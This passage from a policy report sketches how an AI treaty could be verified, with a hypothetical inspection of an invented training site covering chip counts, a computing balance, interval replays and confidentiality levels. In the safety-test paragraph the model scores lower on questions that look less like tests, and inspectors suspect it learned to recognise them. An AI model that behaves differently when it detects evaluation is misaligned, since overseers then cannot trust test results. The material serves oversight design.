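Trade gave chemical companies a reason to accept inspection, and AI developers may not have a similar reason. An AI treaty might also restrict the developers' main product. Scher and colleagues admitted that their proposed treaty would impose costs on industry and give up the American lead in AI.

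Access to chips is the best substitute. Their draft would normally let members buy AI chips from one another and require sellers to refuse non-members. This would attract countries that import chips, but would do less for American companies that already have them. Belfield suggested that governments could bar developers from accumulating large numbers of chips unless they accept oversight. That would also work in the United States, but it would compel developers rather than offer them a trade advantage.

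Either way, the leverage may not last, because it depends on chip manufacturing staying concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one.

### An inspection of an invented training site

Suppose the United States has joined an AI treaty with an inspectorate like the OPCW. Developers must declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations, send fingerprints to the inspectorate as training proceeds, and pass agreed safety tests before releasing a model. The inspectorate selects the invented developer from the previous section, which has 100,000 chips at one site and has declared one run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days.

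**Notice.** The inspectorate gives the U.S. National Authority 48 hours' notice, and officials telephone the company. The government has already accepted the four inspectors after consulting the company. Meanwhile, the host team helps the staff list the company's secrets: the model's architecture, its reward rules, the sources of its data, and the names of customers and research projects. The inspectorate already has the fingerprints and activity records for the 90 days, so the company cannot change them.

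**Arrival and chip count.** The inspectors leave their phones and computers at the gate and use machines that both sides have examined. After a briefing and a tour, they check the chips' identifiers against the declared inventory, a method that Wasil and colleagues described for data centres. Checking all 100,000 would take too long, so they choose 300 at random. If the company had secretly moved 1,000 chips to another site, the chance of finding at least one missing would be:

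1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

**The computing balance.** On the second day, the inspectors compare what the chips could have done with what the company says they did. They see totals for each kind of work and a random selection of job records with the project names covered. In units of 10²⁶ operations, the account is:

3.11 available = 1.00 declared run + 1.15 customers' questions + 0.76 experiments + 0.20 unexplained

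The staff find records of a run that failed and had to restart, which explains 0.15. The remaining 0.05 is only 1.6 per cent of the total, but it amounts to 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is half the amount that the invented treaty requires developers to declare and five times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A similar percentage at the thiodiglycol plant would be less than a tonne of an ordinary chemical. A computing balance therefore has to be much more precise than a chemical one to rule out a forbidden run.

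The inspectors then look at how much data passed between the chips. With the methods of 2025, training required much more of this traffic than answering customers' questions did, so the volume can suggest which kind of work the chips were doing without revealing its content. They find no sign of training during the unexplained hours and record a small unresolved difference.

At the site's average speed, repeating 60 of the training run's 1,000 intervals, as in the earlier example, would occupy every chip for about 42 hours and cut off the company's customers. The inspectors therefore choose only ten intervals, which take about seven hours to repeat. If the company had lied about 50 intervals, the chance of choosing at least one would be about 40 per cent. A machine kept permanently at the site to repeat a few intervals every week would be more thorough and less disruptive.

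For the safety test, the inspectors run 100 secret questions on a sealed machine and see only the score. The model passes, but it does noticeably worse on questions that look less like a test. The inspectors ask whether its training taught it to recognise tests. The company objects to showing them the reward rules, which it calls its most valuable method. The two sides agree that one inspector, from a country with no competing developer, will read the rules for three hours on a company screen without taking notes. The inspector finds nothing that rewards recognising tests.

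The company and the host team check the draft inspection report before it leaves the site. They classify its contents using the OPCW's three levels and add a "site only" level, like the one in the 1991 draft of the chemical treaty, for material that the inspectorate is never allowed to hold.

| Item | What leaves the site | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The total and the result of the check | Protected |
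| Computing balance | Totals and the unexplained amount | Highly Protected until the model's release, then Protected |
| Weights and checkpoints | Fingerprints only | Weights: site only; fingerprints: Restricted |
| Reward rules | One sentence with the inspector's conclusion | Rules: site only; conclusion: Protected |
| Test questions | All of them, with the inspectors | Highly Protected |
| Test score | The score and the difference between question types | Highly Protected until release |
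| Notes on weak security | Whether the site met the standard | Notes: site only; result: Protected |

The whole report is Highly Protected because it contains the computing balance and the test score. If the inspectors put both in an annex, more officials can read the rest. The company keeps a copy, and other governments learn only that the site has one small unresolved difference.

**The leak.** Eight months later the inspector who read the reward rules resigns and breaks the two-year ban by joining a developer abroad. The new employer's next model is a sudden improvement, and the American company estimates its loss at $2 billion. The access records show who opened the file and for how long, but not what the inspector told anyone.

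If an AI treaty copied the chemical exemption, the inspectorate would not be liable for an inspector leaking a company's method. The U.S. law that makes the government liable for chemical inspectors does not cover AI, so Congress would have to pass another. Even then, a company that had to wait a year before suing, as chemical companies do, might find its method obsolete before the case began.

Developers could pay into a shared fund instead. If eight companies each contributed $50 million a year, the fund would take five years to collect $2 billion, so it would have to cap its payments at first or borrow against a government guarantee. An inspector's home country could also agree to repay part of any loss the inspector caused, which would give it a reason to choose its candidates carefully.

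These arrangements would not be enough if someone stole the weights. The developer would lose its product, and criminals could use the model against people unconnected to the company or the inspection. An AI treaty would have to specify which government compensates those victims, and the host country is the obvious candidate because it controls the security of the site.
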